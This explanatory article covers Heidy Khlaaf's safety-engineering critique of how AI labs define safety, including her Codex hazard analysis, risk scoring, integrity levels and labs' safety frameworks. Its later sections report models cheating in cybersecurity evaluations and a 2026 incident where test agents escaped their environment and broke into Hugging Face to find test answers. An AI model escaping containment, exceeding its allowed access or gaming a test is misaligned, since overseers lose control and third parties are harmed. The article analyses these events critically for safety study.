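# Heidy Khlaaf's safety-engineering critique of how frontier labs define AI safety

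## Khlaaf's work and the vocabulary of safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a US policy research organisation. Her central claim is that the companies building the most capable AI models use the terms of safety engineering without following its methods. Engineers consider a system safe if it does not harm people, the environment or assets, even when it does exactly what its makers wanted. Showing this requires a defined use, a search for the ways the system could do harm, and an agreed limit on the risk. Khlaaf argues that AI developers often use "safety" to mean something else, such as evidence that a model behaves as they intended.

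Khlaaf trained in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, and worked for years in the certification of safety-critical systems. Her argument draws on both of these older fields.

### Formal verification

Khlaaf earned her doctorate at University College London in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a precisely stated property. Such a proof covers every possible run of the program, including runs that never end, whereas testing covers only a sample.

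Cook, Khlaaf and Piterman work through a small example in *On Automation of CTL\* Verification for Infinite-State Systems*, a paper from Khlaaf's time at the university. A program sets a number x to 1 and enters a loop. On each pass, it may either repeat the loop, leaving x unchanged, or exit and set x to 0 permanently. It is false that x stays at 1 on every run, because the program may exit, but true that x stays at 1 on at least one run, because the program may loop forever. No test could show that such a run exists, because every test stops after some number of passes and the program might exit on the next one.

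*Verifying Increasingly Expressive Temporal Logics for Infinite-State Systems* (Cook, Khlaaf and Piterman, 2017) describes temporal logic as a formal system for reasoning about propositions "qualified in terms of time", such as statements about what happens eventually, always or on some possible run. For programs with infinitely many possible states, earlier automatic tools handled either statements about whole runs or statements about the points at which runs branch. CTL\* is a logic that mixes the two, and automatic checking of it already existed for programs with finitely many states. Cook and colleagues built the first known fully automatic tool that could prove CTL\* statements for infinite-state programs. In the example, the tool adds a second variable that holds a prediction of how many times the program will loop before exiting, with a negative number meaning "never". Where the prediction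 is negative, x stays at 1 whatever happens next, and an ordinary checker can confirm that. The tool then eliminates the prediction by checking whether any value of it makes the original claim true, and the negative values do. The three researchers tried the tool on code from device drivers and other industrial software. It did not support recursion or concurrency, and it could fail to find a proof of a true statement.

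Learned models pose a different difficulty. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) points out that formal methods assume engineers can determine what a system does by how they design and build it. The design of a machine-learning model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Engineers choose the network's structure, the training procedure and the data, but the model's behaviour depends on the numerical values that training produces. Even a flawless proof about the training code would not show whether the finished model can recognise a cyclist.

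Once training stops, the model is a fixed mathematical function, so one could try to prove things about it directly. Researchers have done so, for example with pointwise robustness, the property that a model withstands a specified kind of disturbance around one given input. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a large report on AI oversight that Khlaaf co-authored, reviewed these attempts and judged that they fell short of supporting claims about whether a system works or can be relied on. The report gave three reasons: it is hard to state formally what a model should do, some models are hard to represent as mathematical objects, and real models are usually too large for the available techniques. More computing power may ease the last problem but does not help with the first, since nobody can write down the formula for "there is a cyclist in this picture".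 The argument therefore rests on the lack of a formal specification as well as on Khlaaf's remark about learning.

Formal methods are still useful for the ordinary software around a model. Brundage and colleagues describe an analysis of YOLO, a widely used program for recognising objects in images, that found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero in the training code. In one case Khlaaf cites, an error of this kind caused uncontrolled acceleration when a calculation returned "not a number".

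### From safety-critical systems to AI

After her doctorate, Khlaaf joined the British consultancy Adelard as a research consultant. Her biography for a conference talk, *Standards We Love (for assuring and verifying safety-critical systems)*, describes the job as evaluating, specifying and verifying safety-critical systems and contributing to the standards that govern them. According to the AI Now Institute, she has led audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants, under standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and DO-178C, which covers aircraft software.

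She was a senior consultant at the firm when the 2020 report appeared, as Adelard's *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a news item about it, records. The report began from a complaint that AI companies had published many ethical principles and outsiders had little means of checking whether they kept to them. Airline passengers, Brundage and colleagues observed, trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technical checks behind it, and not because of the manufacturer's publicity. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them, and offered ten recommendations to that end:

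- On institutions, they called for work on independent auditing, for red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses), for rewards to people who report bias and safety flaws, and for more sharing of information about incidents.
- On software, they asked for audit trails in safety-critical uses, research into how models reach their outputs, and common tools for protecting privacy in machine learning.
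- On hardware, they proposed security features for AI chips, a detailed measurement of the computing power used in a single project, and public funding of computing power for academics.

Khlaaf is listed seventh of the report's 59 authors, who appear roughly in order of contribution, and she attended the April 2019 workshop that led to the report. No section is credited to her by name. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every part. In 2023 she criticised how AI researchers use red teaming, one of the methods the report recommends.

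According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code, at OpenAI and developed a risk framework for it. The institute, which now employs her, calls the framework "a de facto methodology used across AI labs". Khlaaf therefore criticizes the labs' evaluations as someone who helped design one.

She was then engineering director of the AI assurance team at Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, which published her paper on risk assessment in March 2023. While there, she led the evaluations of models' hacking abilities for the launch of the UK AI Safety Institute. Her publications for the firm include an assessment of YOLOv7, a later version of the vision software, that lists 11 security vulnerabilities.

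The best-known result from this period is LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation for AI. Tyler Sorensen, a member of the assurance team and a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, discovered it, according to Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), which he wrote with Khlaaf. On affected chips, one program could read data that another program on the same machine had left in a small, fast region of memory. With a language model running on one AMD card, about 181 megabytes leaked per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision.

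The team had worked since September 2023 with the CERT Coordination Center, which handles the disclosure of software flaws, to warn the manufacturers. Their responses varied a good deal. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, give the position on 1 February 2024:

| Manufacturer | Affected? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes, some devices | First replied on 13 January 2024; confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 processors, while a MacBook Air with the M2 still appeared vulnerable |
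| AMD | Yes | Confirmed the flaw and was still investigating remedies |
| Qualcomm | Yes, some devices | Issued a firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | Yes, some chips, as Google confirmed | Released a fix in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | No | Both confirmed that their devices were not affected |
| Intel | Not observed in the two chips tested | Did not reply |

LeftoverLocals was a security problem. Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from hostile people or conditions around it, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. The two can overlap, since an attacker may use a system to harm the public. The LeftoverLocals fault was in the hardware, not the language model, so examining the model's answers would not have exposed the leak.

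By 2025 Khlaaf was chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute (*AI Now Chief AI Scientist Dr. Heidy Khlaaf Included on TIME 100*, 2025), and her work had expanded to include military uses of AI. She remains critical of the labs. After OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, she blamed OpenAI in an interview for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" (AI Now Institute, *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*).

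### Hazards, risks and requirements

An automated car illustrates the difference between a system requirement and a safety requirement. A system requirement states what the system must do to meet the needs of its makers or users, such as carrying a passenger along a chosen route. A safety requirement limits the harm the system may do while meeting those needs. The car must avoid collisions, for example, because it could follow its route perfectly and still run someone over.

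A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, such as a car's failure to detect a cyclist at dusk. Risk combines a hazard's severity with its probability. The same failure in the same car is a small risk on a closed test track and a large one in a city.

Khlaaf starts from hazards rather than failures or accidents, partly because the connection between a single failure and an accident is often unclear. The reason that matters more for her dispute with AI developers is that a system can do harm when nothing has failed. Suppose a car takes the fastest route, as specified, and that route passes a school gate at closing time. The children are in danger even though every component works. Khlaaf places alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human intentions or values, among the system requirements, because intentions and values are a kind of need.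 On her account, even a well-meant specification requires a separate search for hazards.

Engineers check a design through verification and validation. Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, for instance that a car brakes within a set distance once it has detected an obstacle. Validation establishes that the system serves its purpose in its real setting, for instance that cars built to this specification avoid collisions on actual streets. Formal verification is the strictest form of verification, but it cannot replace validation, because a proof that the car meets its specification would not reveal that the specification omits cyclists.

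The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Brundage and colleagues describe a common way of building one from claims, arguments and evidence. For the car, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on a particular motorway in clear weather. Narrower claims, such as those about braking and detecting obstacles, would support it. Each would have evidence from tests, analysis or past experience, and an explicit argument for why that evidence supports the claim. In many industries, a regulator must find the argument convincing before granting a certificate. The top claim must specify the motorway and the weather because the same evidence would provide little support for a claim about driving in a city in snow.

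"Acceptably" needs a standard, and one that British safety regulation uses is "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the money, time or trouble a further measure would take is grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. Under this standard, the car's maker would probably have to add a second camera but would probably not have to limit the car to walking pace, even though that would save lives. The standard leaves room for judgement, but the maker must show why a further precaution is not worth taking.

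### Random and systematic failure

Hardware fails randomly when it wears out or breaks. Heat or radiation may damage a circuit in the car's camera, for example, and engineers can't predict when a given circuit will fail, but they can measure how long such circuits last on average. Software failures are systematic, which means they come from the design and recur whenever the same circumstances do. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two strands of a program wrongly use the same stored value at the same time. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, treats a systematic failure as one that can be removed only by changing the design, the documentation or some similar factor.

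The difference determines which precautions work. A second camera protects the car if the first one fails, but a second copy of a faulty program will make the same mistake at the same time. Software standards therefore prescribe more rigorous development methods as the permitted chance of failure falls, which engineers express as a scale of Safety Integrity Levels.

Some AI researchers had proposed borrowing a hardware technique, Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which engineers work out how each component of a system might fail and with what result. Khlaaf objects that the technique finds defects in parts, while the harms of a learned model tend to arise from the behaviour of the whole. A model's error rate on a set of test images is a measured failure rate, but it holds only for conditions like those of the test. A car trained mainly on daylight footage could have a low average error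 rate and still miss most cyclists at dusk, for the same reason each time.

This difficulty also affects Khlaaf's approach. Her definition of risk requires a probability, and she concedes in her 2023 paper that estimating the probability of failure in AI systems is an open problem, which she does not try to solve there.

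## Assessing an AI system by its hazards and conditions of use

At OpenAI, Khlaaf applied these ideas to Codex, a language model the company had trained on public code from GitHub. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and some of its results. The method is a hazard analysis, a systematic search for a system's hazards, their causes and their effects. The paper's worked example is the Codex API, the service through which outside users send the model a prompt and receive code.

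### The hazard analysis of Codex

The team first tested what Codex could do. Engineers who assess a pump or an aircraft already know roughly what it can do and how it tends to fail, but nobody knew this about large language models. Existing tests of code-writing programs mostly used small, tightly specified tasks. The team therefore used measures from formal specification to assess how abstract a prompt was and how much reasoning it required. Codex did fairly well with relationships between two or three variables but struggled with four or more. It never correctly solved a task in which several processes had to coordinate while running at the same time. It also could not write a whole system from high-level requirements, such as those for an aircraft.

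The team then listed six sources of hazards: the model's applications, its alignment, the design of the surrounding system, legal oversight, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They used "alignment" to mean how closely the model's behaviour matched its user's intentions.

Each hazard needs a severity category. The team started from the US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), which measures severity by injury, environmental damage and financial loss. On that scale, a program that rejects loan applicants because of their race could rate as negligible, since it injures nobody and may cost less than $100,000. The team therefore defined four kinds of loss that a language model can cause: direct harm; incitement, manipulation or radicalisation; discriminatory harm; and consequential error. The last covers false information that leads people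 or institutions to make damaging misjudgements, but not trivial errors such as a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating.

| Category | Department of Defense | Khlaaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million | Death, permanent total disability, direct harm, loss of the system, or irreversible significant environmental damage |
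| 2 | Permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | Permanent partial disability; injuries, incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discriminatory harm that may put several people in hospital; consequential error affecting many people; or reversible significant environmental damage |
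| 3 | Injury that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Injury or consequential error affecting a few people, or reversible moderate environmental damage |
| 4 | Injury that costs no working day, minimal environmental damage, or a smaller loss | Injury or consequential error with no long-term harm, or minimal environmental damage |

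The department's standard allows tailored definitions of the categories if the responsible body formally approves them, and an earlier edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, advised fitting them to each programme. However, the team's definitions are looser than the old ones. Category 1 lists direct harm beside death, but the team defines direct harm to include emotional injury and damage to property. One assessor could therefore put an upsetting answer in category 1 while another put the same answer in category 4.

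Probability has five levels: frequent (A), probable (B), occasional (C), remote (D) and improbable (E). The team had little data on how often a model like Codex caused harm, so they judged the level, using the capability tests as a guide. Four severity categories and five probability levels give 20 possible codes, which make up the Hazard Risk Index. A code such as 2B means a critical harm that will probably occur. Each code leads to one of four decisions:

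| Decision | Codes |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable: stop operations and fix the problem immediately | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A |
| Undesirable: senior management accepts or rejects the risk | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C |
| Acceptable with management review | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
| Acceptable without review | 4C, 4D, 4E |

The final steps are to choose controls, score the hazard again and check that the controls work. One published entry concerns buggy prompts. A programmer asks Copilot, a coding assistant built on Codex, to improve code that contains a mistake. Codex continues the pattern and suggests vulnerable code, which compromises the security and privacy of people who use the software. The team scored this hazard 2B, which is unacceptable. They proposed scanning suggestions with security tools, training the model to block malicious ones, and documenting the model's limits. With these controls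 the score became 2C, meaning that the harm would be just as severe but less frequent, and senior management could decide whether to accept the risk.

That second score is a forecast, and Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that how much each control lowers a score is an open question. The Department of Defense calls this kind of projected level a "target risk" and requires a programme to validate its controls before anyone accepts the remaining risk. The department also ranks procedures, training and written warnings as the least effective controls. By that ranking, documenting the limits of Codex would do less than automatic scanning to lower the score to 2C.

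### A low score that depended on weak coding

Another entry covers a scenario in which a hostile state or political group describes a weapons or aerospace system in general terms, and Codex writes part of it. People could die, so the severity is 1. The team rated the probability E because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. A score of 1E is acceptable with management review.

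The proposed controls would limit how many requests a user could make and restrict the generation of helper functions, small routines that programmers combine into larger programs. These controls changed the score to 3E, which leads to the same decision as 1E. The lower severity is odd, since a limit on requests would seem to make a weapon harder to build rather than less deadly once built, and the entry doesn't explain it.

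A change in probability would matter much more. At 1D the decision would pass to senior management, and at 1C the company would have to stop operations. The leading models of 2026 can complete long software projects that were far beyond Codex, so the stated reason for the E no longer holds. That alone does not justify a 1C score for a current model, because building a weapon also takes materials, money and expertise outside software, and a model's safeguards may block some requests. But an assessor would need evidence about those obstacles to justify keeping the low rating. Khlaaf and colleagues expected this risk to grow as models improved and called for continuous evaluation of the model's capabilities.

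Judgements of this kind can go out of date quickly. In July 2023, Brown and Khlaaf wrote in *Trail of Bits's Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, a submission to the White House science office, that language models did no better than random guessing at finding vulnerabilities in programs that nobody had discussed online. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Methods borrowed from hardware and security

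Other researchers had tried to assess AI with methods from hardware engineering and computer security. In her 2023 paper for Trail of Bits, Khlaaf explains why these methods fit poorly.

Failure Modes and Effects Analysis examines a machine part by part and relies on knowing what each part should do and how often it breaks. The numerical values inside a learned model do not wear out as circuits do, and engineers have not assigned each one a function. Khlaaf still accepts the method as part of a wider assessment.

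Security specialists often rank weaknesses with scoring schemes such as DREAD and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Some researchers proposed using DREAD to rank the harms that the public reports in AI systems. Khlaaf objects that these schemes score individual vulnerabilities rather than examine the whole design, and she notes that critics have found the scores subjective. Her main objection is that security differs from safety. A lending model that discriminates against some applicants, for example, harms them without any attacker. She would include security analysis within a safety assessment.

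Software safety is a closer match, but many of its rigorous development methods do not work on learned models, and equivalents for these models are still missing or unfinished. Khlaaf suggests extending the same rigour to training data, for example by documenting where the data came from and what it contains.

### The operational design domain

In the 2023 paper, Khlaaf also criticizes the Codex analysis, writing that its hazard sources are too general to support a systematic search and that it is unclear how to carry out the assessment across many applications. The hazard source "Applications", for instance, covers everything from hiring to weapons.

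Her remedy comes from automated driving. An operational design domain is a statement of the specific conditions under which a system should work properly. For the automated car described earlier, these would be a particular motorway and clear weather. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular design against specific requirements, and do not certify vehicles in general. Khlaaf argues that assessing a general-purpose model for every possible task is intractable, and that assessors should instead examine each intended use separately. For each one they work through five categories:

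- The application or domain is the field of use, such as health, law or finance.
- Users and agents include the people who use the model, those it makes decisions about, those whose data it learned from, and anyone who supervises it.
- The vector is the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data, a sensor or the user interface.
- Protected characteristics include race, age and disability.
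- Assets are things an organisation needs to protect, such as data, money and computing power.

Khlaaf lists 17 applications, 8 kinds of user or agent, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, not counting finer subdivisions. Taking one item from each list gives 17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 108,528 combinations, or 6,384 for a single application. Assessors can dismiss many of these quickly, and the lists make them less likely to overlook a group of people or a part of the system.

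One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that looks for skin cancer in images. The hazard is that the training data underrepresents some groups of patients, so the program may miss a cancer or classify it as benign when someone uses it on non-white skin. The application is human health, the agent is the end user, the vector is the training data, the protected characteristic is race and the asset is data. Khlaaf scores the hazard 2B, which is unacceptable under the Codex table. She gives no reason for choosing category 2, although a missed cancer can kill. Category 1 would give 1B, which is also unacceptable. The spaces for controls and a second score are blank, so the example shows how to find and rank a hazard but not how to make the system acceptable.

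Dividing the assessment by intended use can miss harms from unintended uses, which may include some of the worst. The Alignment Research Center, which tests models for dangerous abilities, raised this problem in a 2023 comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. According to NTIA, the center considered it insufficient to test a system only under the terms of its intended deployment, and wanted testers to be able to retrain the model and use other widely available tools. The weapons entry for Codex supports this point, since no developer would list weapons for hostile groups as an intended use. Khlaaf does want assessors to consider how a system might leave its operational design domain. However, a driving system can be prevented from starting outside its permitted area, while a general chatbot accepts requests on almost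 any subject. A hospital could use Khlaaf's method to assess a diagnostic tool, but the developer of the underlying model would also need broader tests for misuse.

### Judged probabilities

In the buggy-prompt entry, changing the probability rating by one letter can make the difference between stopping operations and asking senior management. The method therefore depends heavily on how well assessors can judge probability. Khlaaf left this problem open in 2023 and expected a solution to require techniques from fields ranging from machine learning to social science. Until such techniques exist, her scores can be criticized as subjective, just as she criticized security scores.

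Assessors also have to decide whether they are rating a single item or a whole fleet, because the Department of Defense defines each probability level for both. "Occasional" means likely to happen at some point in the life of one item, or several times across a fleet. Khlaaf and colleagues do not specify which definition they used for Codex, and a model that serves many programmers is more like a fleet.

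Brown and Khlaaf cite a finding by Hammond Pearce and colleagues that Copilot produced vulnerable code about 40% of the time. At that rate, a million suggestions would include 400,000 vulnerable ones, and controls that removed nine in ten would still leave 40,000, far more than "several times" suggests. The levels are based on actual harms, though, and many vulnerable suggestions probably never hurt anyone. To justify a C, assessors would need to estimate how many do, and the published entry contains no such estimate.

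Khlaaf's two papers use probability, but the military standard offers another way to assess software. According to the Department of Defense, the chance that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine, and past data cannot supply it. The department therefore combines severity with how much control the software has over equipment. Software that only informs an operator's decisions ranks low. Software that controls dangerous equipment, with no chance for anyone to intervene, ranks highest. If the failure of such software could kill, developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code.

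Under the military approach, an AI agent that acts without supervision would rank higher than a model that only makes suggestions, even if both made the same number of mistakes. The approach would not solve the whole problem, because analysing code reveals little about what a model has learned.

### Capability and alignment in the Codex analysis

Khlaaf later criticised AI labs for equating alignment with safety and for relying on capability tests. The Codex analysis may seem to contradict that criticism because it starts with capability tests and includes alignment among its sources of hazards.

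The capability tests are compatible with her critique because they informed the later steps, in which the team considered uses, harms, probabilities and controls. Khlaaf still recommended this order a year later in *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, which advises testing capabilities for a specific application to inform a risk assessment. The weapons entry comes closer to the practice she criticises, because the team inferred a low risk almost entirely from the model's inability to do the task. A lab that reasons the same way today could cite it as a precedent.

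The two papers' wording on alignment conflicts. The Codex team treated misalignment as a possible cause of unsafe behaviour, while Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. The underlying positions are easier to reconcile. Misalignment belongs in a search for hazards because a model that fails to do what its user wants can cause harm, as the buggy-prompt entry shows. But alignment does not establish safety, since a model can also cause harm by doing exactly what its user wants. The Codex analysis covers such cases under sources of hazard other than misalignment, including the case of a hostile group that gets the weapons code it asked for.

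Khlaaf's position changed more clearly on who should accept a risk. In the Codex table, the company's senior management decides whether to accept undesirable risks. In her submission to NTIA, Khlaaf argues that legislatures and regulators must help set the limits on acceptable risk, because otherwise the public implicitly accepts limits chosen by companies with an interest in selling the technology.

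### Submissions to the US government and uptake

Trail of Bits (2023) published that submission in June in response to NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*. The agency wanted to know how developers could give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective and safe. Khlaaf recommended that independent auditors check specific claims about a system, each tied to an operational design domain. A good benchmark score could support a claim but not replace it, since the benchmark might have little to do with the system's actual use.

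She recommended safety cases for critical uses, and pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration already requires them for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. She considered this process too demanding for less critical uses and wanted most rules for AI to follow those of the sector where it is used. She also opposed a general licensing scheme for AI because, in her view, AI systems contain no unique software components, so a scheme broad enough to cover them would hinder software as a whole.

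Khlaaf responded to the complaint that oversight slows innovation by saying that developers had published no evidence of the costs of oversight, which the British standard of "as low as reasonably practicable" would require them to show.

Brown and Khlaaf made many of the same recommendations to the White House in July. They also asked for public investment in systematic tests of models' hacking abilities. Testing at the time relied mainly on manual experiments.

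NTIA published its conclusions in March 2024. It favoured stricter requirements for riskier systems and reported that some commenters supported rules tailored to each sector. It also said audits should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limits. These conclusions resemble Khlaaf's recommendations, but other organisations had also asked for risk-based and sector-specific rules, so the resemblance is weak evidence of her influence.

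The 2023 paper reuses the loss definitions and severity categories from the Codex analysis with some changes, and both government submissions cite the two papers. These three later documents are all Khlaaf's own work. The AI Now Institute credits labs with using the Codex framework but does not name them or say which steps they adopted.

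## Safety, alignment and capability in the labs' frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI lab's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, argue that these policies borrow terms from safety engineering and change their meanings, a practice they call "safety revisionism". They worry that an official who is told a model has a safety case will approve it, assuming it has passed the checks that the term normally implies.

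### Alignment as a system requirement

Khlaaf treats alignment as one kind of system requirement. A system can cause harm while meeting its requirements, so an aligned system may still be unsafe.

Alignment researchers can object that they study this kind of harm too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, discusses a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because nobody told it to avoid the vase. A defender of alignment could also say that people value not being hurt, so a system that hurts them was never aligned.

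Khlaaf answers that even a system built around values meant to prevent harm needs risk assessment and extra oversight, because complex systems fail in ways nobody has explored. This is a good answer to a lab that offers alignment as proof of safety, because if "aligned" includes "harms nobody", someone still has to search for hazards before calling a system aligned. It is a weaker answer to alignment research, because researchers who look for ways a specification can go wrong are already doing part of hazard analysis, even if they call it something else.

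### Capability tests and red-teaming

Labs decide which safeguards a model needs largely by testing what it can do. Khlaaf and West object that these capability evaluations are not tied to any particular use, even though hazards depend on where and how people use the system. Many of the tests concern broad misuse, such as help with cyberattacks. Khlaaf and West point out that governments have faced the misuse of new technologies before, including nuclear technology and ordinary software.

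Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI labs use the term for probing a model with prompts that might draw out harmful answers, then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and West think the labs probably want boundary testing or stress testing, in which testers try extreme or unusual inputs to find unknown failures. But engineers who run such tests know which system they are testing and what it is for.

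If a hospital uses a chatbot to sort patients by urgency, a red team might confirm that the chatbot refuses to explain how to build a weapon but never discover that it mistakes some heart attacks for indigestion.

However, some abilities are dangerous in many uses. A model that can break into computers is a concern whether it works as a coding assistant or answers customers' emails. Some tendencies also appear across many tasks. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. The institute defines cheating as any action that is prohibited or outside the scope of the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

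Khlaaf and West accept that capability evaluations can be useful when testers combine them with systematic safety thinking, and cite the Codex analysis as an example. The cheating figure could be useful in the same way, because it gives an assessor a reason to look for harmful shortcuts in any product built on the model. Whether a shortcut would hurt anyone depends on what the product can access and who monitors it. A low figure could not show that the hospital's chatbot was safe, because the chatbot's mistakes about heart attacks have nothing to do with cheating.

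### Safety cases and limits on risk

In safety engineering, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from an application. Risk analysis turns that decision into a threshold above which someone must act. The developer then writes a safety case to show that the system stays below that threshold.

Khlaaf and West argue that Google DeepMind's framework reverses this order, because it refers to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". They also object that the framework treats the safety case as a way to reduce risk, when its purpose is to examine the hazards and show that the precautions are enough.

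Khlaaf and West criticize Anthropic's policy as vague. It called for an "affirmative case" that the company's models would not autonomously try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and West find no numerical limit in this claim and no definition of "catastrophe", "undermine" or "autonomously".

They cite a DeepMind page dated April 2025 and an Anthropic page dated September 2023. Labs revise these policies, so neither charge necessarily applies to later versions. Readers can test any version by checking whether it states a measurable risk limit that was set before the company gathered its evidence.

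The charge against DeepMind also depends on what its "robustness target" is for. Engineers often derive narrow targets from a broad limit. For example, they can use a limit on deaths per million miles to work out how reliable a car's brakes must be. DeepMind's target could be a narrow target of this kind. The reasoning is circular only if there is no broader limit behind it. Khlaaf and West say there is none, so both charges depend on that limit being absent.

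Some researchers have tried to adapt safety cases to advanced AI. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four ways to argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe:

- The system is not capable of causing one.
- Outside controls would stop it.
- It is capable of causing one but can be trusted not to.
- Credible AI advisers judge it safe, an argument meant for much more powerful systems.

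These categories give a safety case more structure, but "unlikely" is still not a measurable limit. Khlaaf and West also think Clymer and colleagues misread a common criticism of safety cases, that their writers tend to look for evidence in their own favour. The criticism does not mean that a safety case cannot deal with hazards, and engineers already respond to it by recording "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, which the writers must then answer.

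In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Ibrahim Habli and colleagues take a position closer to Khlaaf's. They want a safety case to cover the whole system and its context, for general-purpose models as well as narrow ones. Khlaaf and West object that the paper also lacks concrete risk thresholds and leaves the question of acceptable risk to "AI advisors". The first objection is odd, because Khlaaf and West themselves say the threshold comes from outside the safety case, so a method for writing safety cases could not supply one. The second is more serious, because an AI advisor may share the faults of the system it is judging.

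### Failure rates and the standard for critical systems

Engineers express some risk thresholds as Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). Each level limits how often a safety function, such as a valve that shuts off a gas supply, may fail when needed. Khlaaf and West use the scale to show what a precise threshold looks like. The last column of the table below gives the calculated number of consecutive successful trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below the level's upper limit.

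| Level | Chance of failure when called on | Risk reduction factor | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 29,956 |

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 trials (n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999)). If one failure occurs, meeting the same 5% threshold takes about 47,000 trials.

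The trials must also resemble the real use, and an attacker makes matters worse by choosing the inputs on which the model fails.

A model that answers 95% of questions correctly fails 5% of the time, so it would only reach SIL 1 if each answer were a safety function. Khlaaf and West conclude that companies are deploying AI systems that perform far below the standards of other fields. The producers of Computer Says Maybe's podcast *Computer Says Kill* are harsher. In their summary of a June 2026 episode featuring Khlaaf, they write that the industry's safety benchmarks mean nothing at best, and at worst prove that today's language models are unsafe.

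However, a SIL rates a safety function, not a model's accuracy at its task. Many wrong answers are harmless, and other parts of a system can catch dangerous ones. Suppose a model that sets drug doses proposes a dangerous overdose 1 time in 20, and a separate limiter fails to block 1 overdose in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a patient receives a dangerous overdose 1 time in 20,000. Khlaaf and West's own description of SILs allows for safeguards elsewhere in the system.

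A model with a high failure rate may therefore still be usable in some critical work, as long as the system does not rely on the model alone. The limiter is also fallible, since it would pass a dose that is normal for most people but dangerous for one particular patient.

### Average human performance

For critical systems, Khlaaf and West reject the argument that an AI system doing a human job is safe enough if it does at least as well as the average person. They argue that safety is about the harm a system causes while attempting its task, and that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. They also cite research on automated driving in which misleading comparisons with human drivers made unreliable systems look acceptable.

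Suppose doctors reading scans miss 5% of cancers, spread across all kinds of patients, and a program misses 4%, all in patients with one unusual kind of tissue. The program beats the average doctor, but it may be useless for those patients, and a second copy would miss the same cancers.

Rejecting the program would also harm patients, because the doctors miss more cancers overall. Khlaaf and West endorse the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which already involves weighing the cost of precautions. Comparing the program with doctors could help show its benefits, but its makers would still need to find out which patients it fails and protect them.

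### The break-in at Hugging Face

Khlaaf and West also accused the labs of a "speculative ascription of autonomy" to their models. An incident in July 2026 tests that charge. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Agents running on the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, reports that the known damage was limited. The agents obtained several credentials and some internal datasets.

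In a September interview that the AI Now Institute shared, Khlaaf said OpenAI had trained the agents to hack and to work together, given them an impossible task and the tools to attack their surroundings, and failed to monitor them. In her view, the agents had no intent of their own and were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set. She suspected their messages to one another imitated old hacker forums in the training data.

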